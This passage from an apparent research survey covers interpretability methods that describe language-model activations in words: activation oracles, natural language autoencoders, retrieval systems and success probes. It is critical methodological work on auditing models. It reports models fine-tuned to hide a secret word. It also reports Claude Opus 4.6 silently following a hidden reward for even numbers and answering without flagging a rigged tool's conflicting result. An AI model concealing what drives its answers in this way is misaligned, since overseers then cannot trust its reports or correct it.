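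Many features seem to mark the phase of a task. In the same study, one feature was strongest while the robot carried an object towards a basket, and 28 of the 30 attempts with the highest activity succeeded. This is unsurprising, because a robot already carrying the object has finished most of the task. The feature could predict success and change sharply at every grasp without causing the arm to move.

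A policy can also be wrong about which phase of a task it is in. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models*, studied robots that close the gripper on empty air, carry nothing to the destination and open the gripper there. They found features that were more active in these attempts than in successes or other failures, then retrained the policies to suppress those features and strengthen ones linked to success. Such errors fell by 21.7 percentage points on average, and task success rose by 22.1. This is stronger evidence than correlation alone, but retraining changes many weights at once, so the improvement may not come from the chosen features.

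A more direct test would be to edit the suspected phase feature for a few steps and observe the robot's next movement. If the feature for "object grasped" drives the arm, switching it on while the gripper is empty should make the robot move toward the destination, and switching it off during transport should make the robot go back to grasp again. If the feature only marks the phase, the robot should carry on as before.

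## Networks that describe a language model's activations in words

Robot policies such as OpenVLA are built on language models, and language models now also act by writing code, searching the web and calling other tools. Developers train them partly by reinforcement learning. The observation is the text in the model's context, including any tool results, and each token it outputs is an action. A second language model can take the activations between observation and action as input and describe them in words.

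In this section, the target model is the language model under study, and the reader is the auxiliary network that describes its activations in words. The reader's description can be right about the text the target model has read without explaining what the model did next, so for each result it matters whether researchers compared the description with the model's input or with its behaviour.

### Asking questions about activations

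Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained readers to answer any question about a target model's activations, whereas the 2020 decoder for the room-exploring agent could give only one-word answers about objects. Their reader, called an activation oracle, starts as a copy of the target model. Its prompt contains the number of the layer that the activations came from, a placeholder token for each activation vector, and a question. After the reader's second layer, each recorded vector v is added to the reader's own activations h at its placeholder:

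h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

If h = (3, 4) and v = (0, 2), the length of h is 5, so h′ = (3, 4) + 5 × (0, 1) = (3, 9). A v of (0, 200) would give the same result. The reader receives the vector's direction but not its length, so it can take vectors from different layers without adjustment.

The oracles trained on about a million examples of three kinds:

- Questions about a target model's instructions. The model might have instructions to talk like a pirate, for example, and the reader has to describe its tone.
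- Yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a film review is positive.
- Predicting up to 20 tokens that came just before or just after the ones whose activations the reader received.

The hardest tests used models that other researchers had fine-tuned to withhold specific information. In a game called Taboo, the target model gives hints for a word such as "moon" but never says it. The word was not in the prompt, and the oracle had trained only on activations from the model before fine-tuning. It named the word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used activations. On three of four tasks of this general type, the oracles matched or beat the best other method, whether or not that method used activations.

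Naming the word comes close to explaining the model's behaviour, because fine-tuning made the hints depend on that word. But the test only checks whether the network names the word. Changing "moon" to "gold" in the activations and checking whether the hints change would test the link to action directly.

The oracles also guess often, because their training did not teach them to express uncertainty. Even a correct answer may be the oracle's own inference. Anthropic's summary of the work gives the example of a model that has detected several things about a user but has not inferred that the user is Irish. An oracle could make that inference itself and report it as the model's.

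### Answering from the recovered prompt

A reader can also succeed by working out from the activations what the prompt said and answering from that. The third training task teaches it to recover earlier text. The control for this is a model that sees the prompt but no activations, which corresponds to probing an agent's raw observation.

In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) ran this control on LatentQA, the method that activation oracles extend. The questions covered six kinds of fact, such as the currency of a country mentioned in the prompt. With Llama 3.1, the reader answered 64% correctly from the activations, and the same model answered 64% correctly from the text alone. With Ministral, accuracy was 61% from the activations and 68% from the text alone.

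They also trained a network to rebuild the prompt from the activations and gave only the rebuilt prompt to an ordinary language model. This scored 82% on the currency questions, compared with 79% for the LatentQA reader. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) reports a similar result for activations from a 24-billion-parameter model. A 0.6-billion-parameter reader, trained to recover the source text without seeing any questions, scored 0.520 on question answering, compared with 0.496 for an activation oracle built from the larger model.

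To test whether a reader's answers come from the target model's activations or from the reader's own training, Li and colleagues invented people with made-up countries, foods and games. The LatentQA reader got every question wrong when only the target model had learned these facts. When only the reader had learned them, it answered between 12% and 45% correctly, depending on the attribute, even though the target model's activations could not have contained the facts. Apparently the reader recognised the names, or at least had learned which made-up answers were possible, and filled in the rest from its own training.

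Oracles can also recover some of the target model's own knowledge that isn't in the prompt. In a related test by Karvonen and colleagues, the target model had learned randomly assigned facts about fictional people, and the prompt contained only a name. Their oracles for open models answered about 14% of the questions correctly, compared with about 5% for untrained readers, and an oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%.

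### How AObench controls for the prompt

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) made this confound a central concern of AObench, a suite of eleven tests. One test gives the oracle activations from identical tokens in different contexts, such as "She opened the box" in a story about a birthday and in one about a bomb. An oracle that recovers only those four words can't tell the two stories apart. If its answers differ in ways that fit the stories, it must be using something else in the activations.

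This control is good but incomplete. The activations differ because of the earlier story, so the oracle could still pass by recovering that story and ignoring how the target model interpreted it.

Bauer and colleagues also changed the training data. They had another language model split the target model's written reasoning in two and write a question about the second part. The question was supposed to be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from its activations. On a scale where guessing scores 0, this change alone raised the average AObench score from 0.244 to 0.310. Adding other changes, such as reading five layers at once, raised it to 0.435.

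In two of the tests, the oracle has to predict what the target model will do next. One is about whether the model is about to revise its reasoning, and the other is about which answer it would give to a multiple-choice question if interrupted. These tests resemble the Sokoban experiments of Chung and colleagues, which also involve no intervention.

In a related experiment, the oracle had to explain why the model was about to revise its reasoning. The original oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 with the activations of the last token and 2.10 with those of the last 50 tokens. That was higher than the target model's score when asked the same question with the full text, but still low.

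A fairer baseline would be a model that sees all the text and has had the same training as the oracle. Bauer and colleagues tested such a model once, early in the project, and it performed about as well as the oracle, but they were too unsure of the result to treat it as strong evidence. If the result is correct, oracles would be no better than a text-only model for monitoring, though they could still show which activations contain a piece of information.

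Linear probes are the other baseline that is hard to beat. When Bauer and colleagues trained oracles for specific tasks, the oracles consistently matched the probes but never clearly beat them. A probe therefore seems the better choice when the question is known in advance and labels are available, because it takes far less compute to run. The oracle's advantage is that it can answer new questions without new training.

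### From an activation to text and back

An oracle can answer only what someone thinks to ask. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, removed the questions. They trained two copies of the target model together. The verbalizer V turns an activation vector into a few short paragraphs, and the reconstructor R has to rebuild the vector from those paragraphs alone. Training minimises

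L = average of ‖h − R(V(h))‖²

The reconstructor learns by ordinary gradient descent. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for text that leads to a better reconstruction. Both were first trained on summaries written by another Claude model, because some early runs without this step produced garbled text. After this initial training, the pair accounted for 30% to 40% of the variation in the activations, and further training raised this to between 60% and 80%.

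Good reconstruction doesn't require true text. Suppose the verbalizer wrote "closed" whenever the activation meant "open", and the other way round. The reconstructor would learn the swapped meanings and rebuild the activations just as well. For any reversible rewriting s of the text,

R(s⁻¹(s(V(h)))) = R(V(h))

so the loss is the same with s as without it. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, make the general argument: a text can contain enough information to identify an activation and still describe it wrongly. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a similar system whose texts picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Linear probes were nevertheless better than its decoder at classifying the same activations.

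A complete swap is unlikely, because both models start with the ordinary meanings of words and a penalty discourages the verbalizer from drifting. Smaller errors are more plausible. For example, the verbalizer might name the same king whenever a text is about a certain dynasty, and the reconstructor would only have to learn that this king stands for the dynasty.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the texts, shuffling their paragraphs and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so the information is probably in the meaning of the words. This doesn't show that the texts are true, because a false statement also keeps its meaning when translated.

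### Invented details

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a language model extract claims about the input from the verbalizer's texts and check them against the real input. A substantial share of the claims were false. For example, one text for a passage on Korean history mentioned a historical source that the passage never cites. The share of false claims stayed roughly level during training, even as reconstruction improved.

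Three patterns help a reader of these texts:

- Claims about the general theme were true more often than names, quotations and other details.
- Claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true.
- Deleting a true claim harmed reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but only on average, so this can't settle whether a particular claim is true.

These checks compare one text with another, so they don't cover claims about the model's reasoning, such as "the model suspects a test", which have no original text to compare with. Such claims are the main reason for using the method.

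In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) extended the method, which reduced the number of false claims and let it draw on several layers and positions at once. They found that long training can make the texts less useful for some auditing tasks, so training for better reconstruction doesn't reliably improve the texts.

### Changing what the model expects to be rewarded

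The reconstructor lets researchers test behaviour by editing the text, turning it back into activations and seeing what the model does.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a verbalizer to describe Claude Opus 4.6's activations in words. A user asked the model for a random odd number, while its system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model always gave an odd number without the formula, but with it nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The verbalizer's description of the activations at the end of the formula did include the reward for even numbers.

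The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in that text. They then rebuilt activations from both versions and added the difference Δ to the model's own activations at that one token:

h′ = h + α‖h‖ · Δ / ‖Δ‖

The model gave odd numbers more often than it did with a random vector, and it still always answered with a number. This experiment tests the model's actions and is more informative than the researchers' earlier one, in which they changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in a text about a rhyme and the model switched its rhyme about half the time. That edit may simply have made the word "mouse" more likely, whereas the reward edit didn't mention odd numbers.

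This is still weak evidence that the model came to expect a penalty. The user had asked for an odd number, so anything that made the model disregard the reward would have the same effect, just as random edits sometimes redirected the Sokoban agent. A better test would change which numbers are rewarded, for example from even numbers to multiples of five, and check whether the model's answers change to match.

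The experiment also gives more evidence about the reconstructor than about the verbalizer, because researchers could write both sentences by hand and compute Δ without reading any activations. If editing a claim known to be false changed behaviour just as well, success would not be evidence that the original claim was true.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call this a toy setting. Small changes to the prompt affected how often the model gave even numbers, and the behaviour could not be reproduced through the public version of the model.

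In another case, closer to how agents work in practice, the researchers gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and a calculation tool rigged to return 492. The model answered 491 without mentioning the conflict. According to the verbalizer's texts, it had worked out 491 in advance and relied on that instead of the tool. The researchers checked this with an attribution graph, which uses gradients to estimate how much each sparse feature contributed to an output. In the graph, too, the early answer contributed more than the tool's result. Most of the evidence for this explanation comes from the graph.

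### Looking up similar activations instead

Describing activations in words may not require training a network for the task. *Retrieval is Enough* (Balasubramanian and Feizi, 2026) presents HARP, a system that stores 26 million activations together with the text around each one. A language model looks up the stored activations most similar to a new one, reads the passages they came from and forms a hypothesis about what the passages have in common. It can also build linear directions for a concept and remove them from the new activation to see what remains. The paper compares HARP with an activation oracle and a sparse autoencoder.

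| Task | Activation oracle | HARP | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret word | 80% | 73% | 51% |
| User's gender, as assumed by the model | 91% | 94% | 72% |
| Detecting a concept (AUROC) | 0.877 | 0.892 | 0.704 |
| Detecting it among closely related texts (AUROC) | 0.756 | 0.856 | 0.693 |

The oracle still did best on secret words, but HARP came close with a single lookup. The 80% for the Taboo game isn't comparable with the earlier 21% for the same game, because Balasubramanian and Feizi used activations from one token instead of the whole prompt and accepted related words, such as "fire" for "flame".

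The title overstates the results in the other three rows. For gender and concepts, HARP wrote 25 pairs of contrasting sentences, averaged the difference between their activations and used the result as a linear probe, instead of relying on looking up passages. These rows therefore support the same conclusion as AObench, that a simple probe does at least as well when the question is known in advance. The concept test also favoured HARP, which scored every token and took the highest value, while the oracle received only the average activation.

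None of the four rows includes a test of an action, but Balasubramanian and Feizi ran one intervention, in which they added HARP's directions to the model's activations as it wrote. The resulting text was more relevant to the intended concept than text written with the sparse autoencoder's directions added (0.78 against 0.42). This shows that HARP's directions can influence what the model writes, but not that the model was using them before the intervention.

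### Success and failure, step by step

Kaur, Padhi and colleagues (2026), in *From Actions to Understanding*, used linear probes to test whether they could tell from a language model's activations, at each step, if its task was going well. They trained the model, Llama-2-7B, on expert demonstrations rather than by reinforcement learning, to carry out tasks in two text simulators, ScienceWorld and ALFWorld.

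A task has only one outcome, so they had to create a label for every step. From each step t, they let the model finish the task N times and averaged the final rewards:

rₜ = (1/N) · Σ r(i)

where r(i) is the final reward of run i. They labelled a step a success if rₜ was typical of successful steps and untypical of failing ones, and a failure in the opposite case. The thresholds limit each kind of labelling error to 10%, provided that new steps resemble the ones used to set them. Steps that fit both groups or neither get no label, so the probes apparently faced only the clearer cases.

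Across four layers and steps 2 to 10, the probes' accuracy was 83% to 100% on familiar kinds of ScienceWorld task, 50% to 100% on unfamiliar ones and 60% to 95% in ALFWorld. The test sets seem to have been small, because every ALFWorld score is a multiple of 5%, as it would be with 20 examples per step.

The ScienceWorld probes were already 100% accurate at step 2, so they may have been detecting which tasks the model usually fails rather than mistakes it had made. A probe given only the task description would show how much of the accuracy comes from identifying the task.

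The predictions are about the model's future success, so they concern its behaviour as well as its input. To test for a causal link, Kaur and colleagues added the direction from failure to success to the activations at step 3 in ScienceWorld. Performance rose by 1.1%, compared with 2.8% to 6.8% for three methods that select better attempts or retrain the model. The gain is so small that the experiment needs a comparison with random vectors of the same size, which Kaur and colleagues don't report.
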